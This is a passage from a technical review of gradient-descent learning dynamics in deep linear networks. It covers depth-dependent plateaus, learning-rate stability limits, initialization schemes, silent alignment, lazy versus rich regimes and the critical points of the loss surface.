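The exponent determines how a weak mode starts to grow. With two matrices, a small $u$ grows at a constant percentage rate. With three or more, that rate increases with $u$, so the mode hardly moves for a long time and then rises abruptly. The saddle at zero is also flatter. With three matrices, the loss near zero is about $\tfrac12s^2 - s\,a_1a_2a_3$, which has no quadratic term, so its curvature at zero vanishes in every direction. In their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) call saddles without a direction of downward curvature non-strict, and warn that gradient descent can slow down so much near them that someone might stop training too early.

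Integrating the infinite-depth equation from $u_0$ to $u_f$ gives

$$t = \frac{\tau}{L}\left[\frac{1}{s^2}\ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)} + \frac{1}{su_0} - \frac{1}{su_f}\right].$$

If the learning rate and the starting strength $u_0$ stay fixed, this learning time goes to zero as $L$ grows. This holds only in continuous time. With discrete steps, the same learning rate would make training unstable once $L$ is large enough.

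### The learning rate has to fall as 1/L

At the solution, where $u = s$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $a_i$ and $a_j$ is the product of $\partial u/\partial a_i$ and $\partial u/\partial a_j$. If all the numbers are equal, this is $a^{2L-2} = s^{2-2/L}$ for every pair. An $L \times L$ matrix with the same number in every entry has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $L$ times that number. The largest curvature is therefore

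$$\lambda = L\,s^{2-2/L},$$

and gradient descent is stable only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$. For $s = 1$, the limit is 1 with two matrices and 0.02 with a hundred. When a task has several modes, the strongest one sets the limit for all of them.

Saxe and colleagues also examined the curvature of the loss during training, in the direction in which all the $a_i$ grow together. It is negative while $u$ is small and largest at the solution, so the curvature at the solution limits how large the learning rate can be.

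The limit also applies when the weights aren't decoupled. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive the largest curvature at each solution that fits the target matrix exactly. They combine this with Mulayoff and Michaeli's lower bound of $L\,s_1^{2-2/L}$, where $s_1$ is the strength of the strongest mode. (Their loss lacks the factor ½, so their figures are twice as large.) Solutions with unequal layers can be much sharper. With two matrices, the curvature is the sum of their squared largest singular values. For a mode with $s = 1$, it is 2 if both layers contribute a factor of 1, but about 100 if one contributes 10 and the other 0.1.

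Above the limit, gradient descent can oscillate without diverging. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* by fitting a fixed matrix, which is equivalent to training on white inputs. Slightly above the limit, the strongest mode settles into a cycle of two values, one below $s$ and one between $s$ and $2s$, while the weaker modes converge. They trained a network of three 50-by-50 matrices on a target with strengths 10, 9.5 and 9. The curvature formula gives learning-rate limits of 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356 for these modes, and each time the rate passed one of these limits, another mode oscillated instead of converging. At still higher rates, the cycles repeatedly doubled in length and became chaotic.

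The oscillations also remove differences between layers that small steps would preserve. Ghosh and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a large learning rate to reach a flat region, then lowering it so the network settles there. They equate the flattest solutions with the balanced ones, but Kamber and Parhi give a counterexample with two matrices, where only the largest singular values have to agree for a solution to be flattest.

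### How large the delay is

Suppose the learning rate is a fixed fraction $c$ of the inverse curvature, $\eta = c/(L\,s^{2-2/L})$. Per training step, the mode strength then changes by

$$\Delta u \approx c\left(\frac{u}{s}\right)^{2-2/L}(s-u).$$

The factor $L$ has disappeared. Close to the solution, the remaining error shrinks at the same rate at every depth, by a factor of $e$ every $1/c$ steps. Taking $1/c$ steps as the unit of time, the learning time is

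$$T_2 = \ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)}, \qquad T_\infty = T_2 + \frac{s}{u_0} - \frac{s}{u_f}$$

for two matrices and for infinitely many. Infinite depth therefore adds a delay of about $s/u_0$ if the mode starts out weak. The table shows the time to reach 0.999 for a mode with $s = 1$. In the last column, every layer starts with a factor of 0.9, so $u_0 = 0.9^L$.

| Matrices $L$ | From $u_0 = 0.001$ | From $u_0 = 0.5$ | From 0.9 per layer |
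|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 323 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 901 | 7.9 | 31,100 |
| ∞ | 1013 | 7.9 | no limit |

An infinitely deep network needs only about 15% more steps than one with two matrices when learning starts from half the final strength, but 73 times as many when it starts from a thousandth. Saxe and colleagues stress that both delays are finite, but a finite delay can still be far too long in practice.

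The first two columns also depend on keeping $u_0$ at 0.001 as layers are added, which requires larger weights in each layer. The factor per layer must rise from 0.032 with two matrices to 0.933 with a hundred. If it stays at 0.9, the end-to-end strength falls exponentially with depth, and the learning time grows roughly as $0.9^{-(L-2)}$, exceeding a billion units with 200 matrices. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and reducing the learning rate as $1/L$ does not prevent it. Learning time can be independent of depth only if the end-to-end matrix starts with appreciable strength in every mode.

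*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves a similar result for small random weights. If each layer starts at a scale $\epsilon$, the time the network needs to leave the neighbourhood of zero does not depend on $\epsilon$ for one matrix, grows as $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for two, and grows as $\epsilon^{-(L-2)}$ for $L \geq 3$ matrices. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore adds a constant to this time for two matrices but multiplies it by 256 for ten.

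All these learning times are measured in training steps. Each step takes about fifty times as much computation with 100 equally large matrices as with two, so even when the number of steps stays constant, the total computation rises in proportion to depth.

### The experiments on MNIST

Saxe and colleagues tested the predictions on the MNIST digits with fifteen depths from 3 to 100 layers of neurons, or 2 to 99 weight matrices. Each hidden layer had 1000 units. The networks were trained to map a 784-pixel image to ten numbers, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Each step used all 50,000 training images. Because the networks are linear, they could calculate the correlation matrix $\Sigma_{yx}$ once and pass it through the layers in place of the images, which made the deepest networks practical to train.

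At every depth they tried twenty learning rates, spaced logarithmically from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, and kept the fastest. They measured learning time as the number of steps until the training error fell below 13,000, or 0.26 per image. That error is close to the lowest a linear network can reach on the task, and much higher than what nonlinear networks achieve.

From decoupled starting weights with $u_0 = 0.001$, learning times rose with depth and then levelled off, and the best learning rate fell as $1/N_l$, where $N_l$ is the number of layers of neurons. The derivation gives $1/L$ with $L = N_l - 1$, but neighbouring values on the grid of learning rates differ by a factor of 1.44, which is too coarse to tell the two laws apart. The overall trend is still clear, because both laws predict that the best rate falls by a factor of more than 30 over the whole range of depths.

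They then compared three other ways to choose the starting weights. Learning time kept growing with depth for independent random weights scaled to preserve the squared length of signals on average. It did not grow with random orthogonal matrices or layer-wise pretraining, and the curves for these two methods coincided. Both were faster than the decoupled weights of the first experiment, which had deliberately started at a strength of only 0.001. At about six layers, scaled random weights were only modestly slower than the other two methods. This could explain why practitioners, who used networks of about that depth at the time, had seen only modest gains from pretraining over well-scaled random weights.

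The delay formula suggests a reason for the slowdown. In a deep product of scaled random matrices, most singular values are close to zero, so most modes start with almost no strength and take a long time to learn. This explanation is only approximate, because the formula requires the product's singular vectors to match the task's, and they don't. Random orthogonal weights don't meet this requirement either, since their end-to-end matrix sends the input pattern $q_\alpha$ to a random direction, not to the output pattern $p_\alpha$. Saxe and colleagues therefore present the depth-independent time from orthogonal weights as an empirical finding, and convergence theorems for such weights came later.

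The $1/L$ law for the learning rate also depends on the architecture. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, analyze wide linear networks with residual connections and find that approximately the same learning rate works best at every depth if each layer's contribution is divided by the square root of the depth. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) reports that the best rate drifts with depth in residual networks without such scaling but stays consistent across depths if the contributions are divided by the depth itself. For nonlinear convolutional and residual networks, *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) predicts that the best rate falls as $L^{-3/2}$, faster than in plain linear networks. Its experiments determine the best rate after one pass through the data, so they concern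 early training, whereas the linear law comes from the curvature at the solution.

### When pretraining helps

Layer-wise pretraining was a common method for deep networks in the years before these experiments. Without using the targets, it trains each layer in turn to encode the output of the layer below so that a decoder can reconstruct it. The whole network then trains on the actual task. Saxe and colleagues showed the effect of this pretraining in a linear network.

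The input correlation matrix has the form $\Sigma_{xx} = Q\Lambda Q^T$. The columns of $Q$ are the principal components of the data, perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of variances. If two matrices learn to reproduce the input, their product approaches the identity. After a finite time it is $QMQ^T$, where $M$ is diagonal with entries approaching 1. Starting from small weights, the two matrices share the work about equally, so the first one becomes

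$$W_1 = R\,M^{1/2}Q^T$$

for some orthogonal matrix $R$. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the task's input patterns $q_\alpha$. For the later task, $W_1$ is a decoupled starting matrix if $Q = V$, and its strengths are close to 1. Pretraining thus provides what fast learning in a deep network requires, if the principal components of the inputs are also the input patterns of the task. One can test this on any dataset by checking whether $V^T\Sigma_{xx}V$ is nearly diagonal.

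For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1. If the target is the first input, the task's only input pattern is $(1, 0)$, which is a principal component, so the condition holds. If the target is the sum of the two inputs, $\Sigma_{yx}$ is $(4, 1)$. The input pattern points between the principal components, so the condition fails.

The condition matters less the longer pretraining runs. If $M$ reached the identity, $W_1$ would be orthogonal. For any orthogonal $V$, it could then be written as $R'V^T$ with $R'$ orthogonal, so it would be a decoupled first layer for every task. This may be why pretrained and orthogonal weights performed similarly on MNIST.

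On MNIST, $V^T\Sigma_{xx}V$ was approximately diagonal. A pretrained network with five layers of neurons and 200 units per hidden layer learned faster than one with small random weights, even counting pretraining time. But the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which shrinks a typical input to about a ten-thousandth of its length by the output. Much of the advantage could therefore come from the size of the pretrained weights rather than their match with the data. The comparison across depths is fairer because its random weights had the right scale, and pretraining still did better as depth increased.

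Saxe and colleagues do not expect the analysis to carry over completely to nonlinear networks. A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear at first, but the solutions become less accurate once its units leave the linear part of the tanh curve.

### Depth separates the modes more sharply

With two matrices, a weaker mode keeps growing exponentially while a stronger one takes off. With more matrices it almost stands still. If all layers start at a small strength $a_0$, a mode takes off after a time of about

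$$\frac{\tau}{(L-2)\,s\,a_0^{\,L-2}}, \qquad L \geq 3.$$

When the stronger of two modes takes off, the weaker one has reached a strength of about

$$u_2 \approx u_0\left(1 - \frac{s_2}{s_1}\right)^{-L/(L-2)}.$$

For strengths of 3 and 1 and three matrices, the weaker mode has grown by a factor of only 3.4, however small the starting weights were. With two matrices and $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, it would have grown by a factor of 100. Deeper networks that start from small weights therefore pass through a stage in which their end-to-end matrix consists almost entirely of the strongest mode.

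Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, show that this kind of separation can temporarily make a classifier much less accurate. They trained linear networks with one, two and three matrices on MNIST, starting from small weights. Accuracy only rose in the network with one matrix, but with two or three it rose early, while the loss had hardly changed, then dropped sharply and recovered much later.

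Their analysis of the case of two matrices explains the early rise and the drop. Starting from very small random weights, the average end-to-end matrix is at first proportional to

$$\sum_\alpha \sinh(2s_\alpha t/\tau)\;p_\alpha q_\alpha^T .$$

For small $t$, $\sinh(2st/\tau)$ is about $2st/\tau$, so every mode is present in proportion to its final strength. The outputs are tiny, but they already rank the classes as the fully trained network would, if the network is wide enough to average out the random part of its weights. Later, growth becomes exponential and the strongest mode grows fastest. If two modes have final strengths of 3 and 1, their ratio starts at the correct value of 3 and reaches 56 by $t = \tau$. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the strongest mode, which usually cannot separate all the classes. Accuracy recovers when the network learns the remaining modes.

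In one synthetic task, the network learns a random function from a set of items to itself. Gusev and colleagues prove that the accuracy of a network with two matrices and a wide enough hidden layer rises to 100% during training, falls to zero and returns to 100%, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero and the task and the network then become very large. If the function is one-to-one, all modes have the same strength and the drop disappears. With a single matrix, accuracy cannot fall by more than the error rate of the final solution.

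For three or more matrices, they prove the rise and subsequent drop in accuracy if one mode is strictly stronger than all the others. The probability that both occur in this order tends to 1 for three matrices and is at least one half for deeper networks. They prove the recovery only for decoupled weights, using the equation for $L$ matrices derived above. In one of their experiments with three matrices, accuracy also dropped on one-to-one functions, which the proof does not cover because no mode is stronger than any other.

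### Tasks with many weak modes

Once a deep network has left the neighbourhood of zero, depth can speed up learning. Watanabe and colleagues study networks with one output and inputs whose variances fall off as a power law, so the task consists of a few easy directions and a long tail of hard ones. A number $p$ describes how difficult the task is. If $p$ is below 1, a large part of the target lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. The loss then falls with training time as

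$$t^{-pL/(1+p(L-1))},$$

and the exponent grows with $L$ from $p$ towards 1. If $p$ is above 1, the loss falls as $t^{-p}$ at every depth.

On a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a set of small synthetic colour images, Watanabe and colleagues estimated $p$ at about 0.48. At this value, reducing the loss to a hundredth of its current level multiplies the training time by about 15,000 with one matrix, 1,200 with two and 530 with three. Bordelon and Pehlevan had earlier derived an exponent that does not depend on depth. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the results disagree because the earlier work took a relation between the growth of the layers and the kernel, which holds for two matrices, and applied it to deeper networks.

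The speed-up comes from the growth of the end-to-end matrix. As the network learns the easy directions, its weights get larger, which makes every later step longer. Larger weights also increase the curvature, so a deeper network may need a smaller learning rate. The theorem does not account for this because it assumes continuous time. The theorem also covers only the time after the network has left the neighbourhood of zero. For difficult tasks, the same exponents hold from standard random weights without a long initial wait, but only when the inputs have very many dimensions, and deeper networks need more dimensions before the advantage appears.

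## Other starting weights and the match with nonlinear networks

Decoupled initialization requires the singular vectors of the task, which nobody has before training. But for linear networks with one hidden layer, exact solutions exist for a much larger set of starting weights. These solutions also explain why small random weights soon behave almost like decoupled ones. The evidence is mixed on whether the same learning curves describe nonlinear networks.

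### A matrix version of the logistic equation

The weights of a network with one hidden layer are balanced if

$$W_1W_1^T = W_2^TW_2 .$$

The two layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and the second layer has its largest gain along the same hidden directions as the first. The condition does not depend on the task. For square matrices, it holds if $W_1 = RDV^T$ and $W_2 = UDR^T$, where $U$, $R$ and $V$ are any orthogonal matrices and $D$ is any diagonal matrix. Gradient descent with small steps conserves the imbalance matrix, so balanced weights stay balanced.

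In 1998, Kenji Fukumizu solved the training equations for balanced weights, including the competition between modes. He stacked the two weight matrices into one matrix $M$ and followed its product with its own transpose:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} W_1^T \\ W_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = MM^T = \begin{pmatrix} W_1^TW_1 & W_1^TW_2^T \\ W_2W_1 & W_2W_2^T \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower left block of $G$ is the end-to-end matrix. The upper left block gives the inner product of the hidden activity for any two inputs, and the two diagonal blocks together determine the neural tangent kernel. With white inputs and balanced weights, the training equations become

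$$\tau\frac{dG}{dt} = HG + GH - G^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \Sigma_{yx}^T \\ \Sigma_{yx} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An equation of this type, with a quadratic term in the unknown matrix, is a matrix Riccati equation. For a single mode it reduces to the logistic equation $\tau\,du/dt = 2u(s-u)$. Its solution is

$$G(t) = e^{Ht/\tau}M_0\left[\,I + \frac1\tau\, M_0^T\left(\int_0^t e^{2Hr/\tau}\,dr\right)M_0\right]^{-1}M_0^T\,e^{Ht/\tau},$$

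where $M_0$ contains the starting weights. The outer factors describe how the weights would grow if they always remained small. The bracket grows along with them and brings the growth to a halt at the target.

Fukumizu's formula requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and both $\Sigma_{yx}$ and the starting end-to-end matrix must have full rank. It is also numerically unstable because it contains growing exponentials that have to cancel. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the formula using only decaying exponentials and extends it to unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. Braun and colleagues compared the new formula with simulations of 50 networks of random sizes on random data, and the difference shrank as they reduced the learning rate.

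Training preserves balance, so the final weights from one task are valid starting weights for the next, and the solution covers sequences of tasks. It shows that forgetting in these networks is complete. After full training on a new task, the loss on an old one is, up to a constant, half the squared distance between the two tasks' matrices $\Sigma_{yx}$, whatever the network learned before.

Prior knowledge can even prevent learning. Suppose a network has learned a mode of strength $s$, so that $a = b = \sqrt s$, and the target then changes sign. Both numbers shrink towards zero together, and the network ends at the saddle point. In simulations, rounding errors push it off the saddle, but only after a long delay. A network with no hidden layer learns the reversed task easily.

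### Lazy and rich learning

Theorists distinguish two ways a network can fit its training data. In lazy learning, the hidden features and the neural tangent kernel barely change, and the network fits the data by combining the features it started with. In rich learning, the features adapt to the task. The usual rule is that large starting weights lead to lazy learning and small ones to rich learning.

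Braun and colleagues found that this rule fails for balanced weights. Large balanced weights learn quickly, along exponential curves, yet they produce the same hidden representation as small ones. The reason is a short calculation. Balance implies

$$(W_1^TW_1)^2 = W_1^T(W_1W_1^T)W_1 = W_1^TW_2^TW_2W_1 = (W_2W_1)^T(W_2W_1).$$

If training starts from balanced weights and reaches the solution $W_2W_1 = \Sigma_{yx}$, then $W_1^TW_1$ must be the square root of $\Sigma_{yx}^T\Sigma_{yx}$, whichever balanced weights it started from. In the earlier example with four items, the hidden activities for the canary and the salmon then have a cosine similarity of 0.37, and those for the canary and the oak have a similarity of 0.14. Large independent random weights are not balanced. Training from them reaches the same end-to-end matrix, but the similarities in the hidden layer do not reflect the task.

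Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the solution to layers of different sizes. They require

$$W_2^TW_2 - W_1W_1^T = \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ is positive if the second layer is larger and negative if the first is. For decoupled weights this means $b^2 - a^2 = \lambda$ in every mode. As $|\lambda|$ grows, the learning curves of all modes approach exponentials with the same rate. Combining $b^2 - a^2 = \lambda$ with $ab = s$ gives the final weights:

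$$a^2 = \sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad b^2 = \sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

For two modes with strengths 3 and 1, this gives the following values:

| $\lambda$ | First layer $a^2$, strong mode | First layer $a^2$, weak mode | Second layer $b^2$, strong mode | Second layer $b^2$, weak mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.41 | 4.16 | 2.41 |
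| 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 10.83 | 10.10 |

At $\lambda = 10$, the large second layer scales both modes almost equally, while the small first layer scales one more than eight times as much as the other. The layer that starts small therefore learns the structure of the task. If the first layer is large instead, the network keeps its initial features and the second layer learns to use them.

This difference does not show up in the neural tangent kernel. For each mode, the relevant part of the kernel is $a^2 + b^2$. At $\lambda = 10$, it rises only from about 10 to 11.7 for the strong mode and to 10.2 for the weak one. By this measure the network is lazy, even though its first layer has learned the task in detail. Dominé and colleagues call this combination the semi-structured lazy regime.

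The features in the first layer matter when the network learns something new. Dominé and colleagues trained a network on a hierarchy of living things, then taught it a new property of one item while holding its other weights fixed. Networks with zero or positive $\lambda$ extended the property to related items, but those with negative $\lambda$ did not. However, unequal layers make the solution more sensitive to small random noise in the weights. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the damage from this noise is proportional to the sum of all squared weights, which in the example is 2.7 times as large at $\lambda = 10$ as at $\lambda = 0$.

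The shape of the network also matters. If a network has more inputs than hidden units and its first layer starts with large weights, that layer passes on only some input directions, which are unrelated to the task, and the second layer cannot recover the others. The network is lazy at first, until the first layer turns towards the input patterns needed for the task. In a network with more outputs than hidden units, large starting weights in the second layer cause the same delay.

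These results require white inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Dominé and colleagues show that a standard random initialization approaches the condition on $\lambda$ as width goes to infinity, so the condition is less artificial than it looks.

### Silent alignment

Small random weights are neither decoupled nor exactly balanced, but they approach both conditions before the loss has visibly changed. While all weights are small, competition between modes is negligible, and the vectors $a$ and $b$ of a mode behave like the two numbers of a decoupled mode near the saddle at zero: their sum grows as $e^{st/\tau}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-st/\tau}$. Suppose both vectors start with length $\epsilon$ and are perpendicular, as random vectors in a wide hidden layer nearly are. Their cosine similarity and the mode strength are then

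$$\cos(a,b) = \tanh\frac{2st}{\tau}, \qquad u = \epsilon^2\sinh\frac{2st}{\tau}.$$

The cosine reaches 0.96 at $t = \tau/s$, regardless of $\epsilon$. For a mode with $s = 3$ and $\epsilon^2 = 10^{-6}$, this happens at $t = \tau/3$, when the mode strength is about $4\times10^{-6}$. The mode reaches half its final strength only at about $2.6\,\tau$.

The coupling between different modes also stays small. The unwanted connection from input pattern 1 to output pattern 2 grows as $e^{(s_1+s_2)t/\tau}$, more slowly than the stronger mode. If the second mode has a strength of 1 and there are 100 hidden units, this connection is typically only about 0.002 when the first mode is half learned. By then the weights follow the decoupled solution closely. In a network with two inputs, two outputs and starting weights of intermediate size, Braun and colleagues found that the coupling peaked when the modes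 were about half learned, and training then removed it.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this early phase silent alignment. They studied networks with a single output, whose target is $s\,\beta\cdot x$ for some unit vector $\beta$. With white inputs and two weight matrices, the kernel soon takes the form

$$\Theta(x,x') \propto x^T(\beta\beta^T + I)\,x' ,$$

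and from then on only its overall size changes. The final network is therefore equivalent to a kernel method, as in lazy learning, except that the kernel has adapted to the task. With $L$ matrices, $\beta\beta^T$ is multiplied by $L-1$, so deeper networks align more strongly.

Depth also weakens the separation in time between alignment and the drop in the loss. With two matrices, smaller starting weights delay only the drop, but with three or more they delay both by the same factor. In simulations by Atanasov and colleagues, alignment still came first.

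If the inputs are not white, the first layer still aligns early, but with $\Sigma_{xx}\beta$, the correlation between inputs and target. The final solution requires alignment with $\beta$, so the network is still learning its features when the loss starts to drop, and the first layer has to turn again as the loss falls.

Martin and colleagues derive silent alignment for networks whose input, hidden and output layers all grow in proportion, so that the number of modes grows too. One layer starts at zero, and the other starts as a random matrix with perpendicular columns of squared length $2\rho$. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the singular vectors of the end-to-end matrix align with those of the task within a time that does not depend on $\rho$, while the loss stays at its initial value. A mode of strength $s$ then appears at about

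$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac1\rho ,$$

which agrees with the decoupled formula to leading order.

The speed of alignment depends on the width. If there are more hidden units than modes, the misalignment on the input side decays exponentially, at a rate set by the weakest mode. If there are fewer, the network has to separate modes of nearly equal strength at the cutoff, and the misalignment decays only as $1/t$. Martin and colleagues conclude that the loss is a poor measure of feature learning, because a network can learn a great deal about the task while the loss is on a plateau.

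### Random weights of ordinary size

Practitioners usually start from larger random weights, which do not approach the decoupled solution before learning begins. Bordelon and Pehlevan developed a theory of this case for any depth, without assuming balanced layers or white training inputs. It takes the width, the number of inputs and the number of training examples to infinity in fixed proportions. In this limit, all entries of a layer's signal follow the same random process, so the whole layer can be described by averages that measure how similar the signals and gradients are at different times in training, and how they respond to small disturbances. These averages obey a closed system of equations that must be solved numerically.

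The theory splits the error on new data into three parts: the error of the average network, the variation due to finite width, and the variation due to limited data. In this theory, the effect of width depends on how one scales the network. In the scaling that gives a constant neural tangent kernel at infinite width, features change less as the network gets wider, so wider networks can learn more slowly and the best learning rate shifts with width. In the mean-field scaling, which makes the initial output smaller, features still change at any width. Wider networks learn faster, and roughly the same learning rate works best at all widths.

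Because of this generality, there is no simple formula for the learning curve. The equations also require a lot of computation for very deep networks or long training runs.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) calculates how one gradient step changes the similarities between inputs in each hidden layer of an infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling. The step adds a rank-one term that points towards the target. In hidden layer $\ell$, its size is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which is 1 in the first hidden layer and 385 in the tenth.

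Alignment with the target does not guarantee better predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to the features before and after the step. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, regression on the new features never beat the best ridge regression on the old ones. The new features helped only if the inputs varied especially strongly along one direction that was also informative about the target.

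### A test with tanh networks

Saxe and colleagues compared the sigmoid learning curve with simulations of a linear network and a tanh network, each with one hidden layer of 32 units. The task had 32 items with perpendicular input patterns, and each item had 1000 properties. They generated the properties from a binary tree with five levels of branching. Each property passed down from the root and flipped with probability 0.1 at every branch, so items on neighbouring branches shared most of their properties.

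The linear network started from small random weights, so the comparison also tested whether the formula works without decoupled initialization. A tanh network has no end-to-end matrix, so Saxe and colleagues computed the correlation between its inputs and its actual outputs and measured how much of each mode this correlation contained. They plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to one of the weakest.

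The formula was a reasonable approximation for both networks, which learned the modes one after another in the predicted order. The paper also measures how far the time of half-learning deviated from the formula in 100 simulations from different random weights. It attributes the delays to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, to the activation function.

The test favoured the linear theory in three ways. The inputs were perpendicular, as the derivation requires. Because a linear map can assign any outputs to perpendicular inputs, the task did not require a nonlinear function. Small starting weights also kept the tanh units close to their linear range at first. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement is "likely to be problem dependent".

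Atanasov and colleagues tested silent alignment on images. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 1000 whitened images. The kernel's alignment with the target settled at about $t = 50$ in their units of training time, well before the loss began to fall at about $t = 300$. A convolutional network with residual connections behaved similarly on 100 whitened colour images, even with the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight. Without whitening, the kernel of a ReLU network kept changing while the loss fell, as the linear theory predicts. Regression with the final kernel then matched the trained network less well than with whitening, but still much better than regression with the initial kernel did.

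Other predictions fail for nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues used their formula to predict how much a network would forget after training on a second task. The predictions were accurate for linear networks, but tanh and ReLU networks typically forgot more than predicted. Their layers quickly became unbalanced, so the conservation law behind the formula no longer held.

### Linear models as a guide to real networks

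Simon and colleagues make the case for deep linear networks in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. These networks reproduce many features of ordinary training, including saddle points, sudden transitions and a strong dependence on the starting weights. They learn one mode at a time, much as nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues value solvable models mainly as a source of mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. They add that any complete theory of deep learning must include these models as special cases.

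Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use this approach in *How are linear representations learned?* to study how directions in the space of hidden activity come to represent concepts during training. Researchers who study language models often assume that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction. In their model, objects have a shape and a colour, and the direction from circles to squares may differ between red and blue objects. The cosine similarity between these two directions, which Yang, Saxe and Latham call abstraction, measures how general the concept of shape is.

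They solve a linear network whose last layer is always optimal for the current features. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the targets. Abstraction then ends at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

If both ratios are 0.25, the final value is 0.6. If the targets contain no interaction, as with separate labels for shape and colour, the final value is 1. Deeper linear networks reach higher values. In a convolutional network trained on images of simple shapes, alignment levelled off well below 1, although earlier theories had predicted perfect alignment at the end of training.

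Yang and colleagues then extend the analysis to infinitely wide nonlinear networks. Networks with the erf activation function approximately follow the linear theory. In ReLU networks, abstraction depends more on the geometry of the inputs and less on that of the targets. Applying either activation function makes the concept directions less consistent. Yang and colleagues found the same effect in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model. When they removed nonlinearities from these models, linear classifiers trained on the hidden activity generalized better. The linear model served as a baseline for measuring the effect of the activation function.

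Relative layer size is one case where linear networks are a poor guide to nonlinear ones. In a linear network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, making either layer much larger than the other leads to lazy learning. Dominé and colleagues do not expect this symmetry in nonlinear networks, where the kernel also depends on which units are active. Kunin and colleagues had already found that a large second layer leads to rapid rich learning in nonlinear networks.

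A deep linear network trained with squared error also uses only two statistics of its data, $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$, so any two datasets with the same correlation matrices lead to exactly the same training. Nonlinear networks can respond to other structure in the data. Simon and colleagues list several solvable nonlinear models that capture parts of this behaviour, but acknowledge that no common framework connects them. Without one, there is no general way to tell in advance which linear predictions will hold for a given nonlinear network.

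## Convergence guarantees and failures over the whole of training

The exact learning curves hold only for special starting weights. For other weights, theorists try to prove that gradient descent reaches a solution and to bound the number of steps it needs. Good gradients at the start do not guarantee convergence to a solution. In a chain with one unit per layer and all weights equal to 1, the initial gradient for each weight is the same size at any depth. But if the target for the product of the weights is −1, gradient descent with small steps shrinks all the weights equally towards zero and never reaches the target.

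### A loss surface without poor local minima

In 1989, Baldi and Hornik proved that a linear network with two matrices has no local minima except global ones. Their proof assumed a hidden layer narrower than the input and output, and they conjectured the same result for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016) proved the conjecture in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* for any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) removed the remaining conditions for squared error by showing that a deep linear network can have a local minimum that is not global only if a network with two matrices has one.

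Kawaguchi also showed that all other critical points (points where the gradient is zero) are saddles. With two matrices, every saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. With three or more, some saddles have no direction of downward curvature.

The survey by Wendin and Altafini describes these points in terms of modes. At every critical point, the end-to-end matrix contains some modes at full strength and none of the others. The loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes, plus the error that no linear map can remove. For the earlier example with two modes of strengths 3 and 1, this gives four cases:

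| Modes learned | Loss | Two matrices | Three or more matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Strict saddle | Non-strict saddle |
| Weak mode only | 4.5 | Strict saddle | Strict saddle |
| Strong mode only | 0.5 | Strict saddle | Non-strict saddle |
| Both | 0 | Global minimum | Global minimum |

The last column is for saddles where the rank of every matrix equals the number of modes learned. Training from small balanced weights approaches saddles of this kind. It learns the strong mode first, so it passes the saddles with losses of 5 and 0.5. Having three or more matrices makes these two saddles, and no others, non-strict.

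The global minima form continuous families. With two square matrices and a target map $A$, $W_1$ can be any invertible matrix as long as $W_2 = A W_1^{-1}$. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies the case where $A$ is the identity, so any invertible matrix and its inverse form a solution. All these solutions have the same expected loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

### Why the surface gives no rate

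Under gradient flow, the weights of a deep linear network stay bounded and converge to a single critical point. Wendin and Altafini derive this from Łojasiewicz's theorem on gradient flows of analytic functions. But the critical point may be a saddle, and the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

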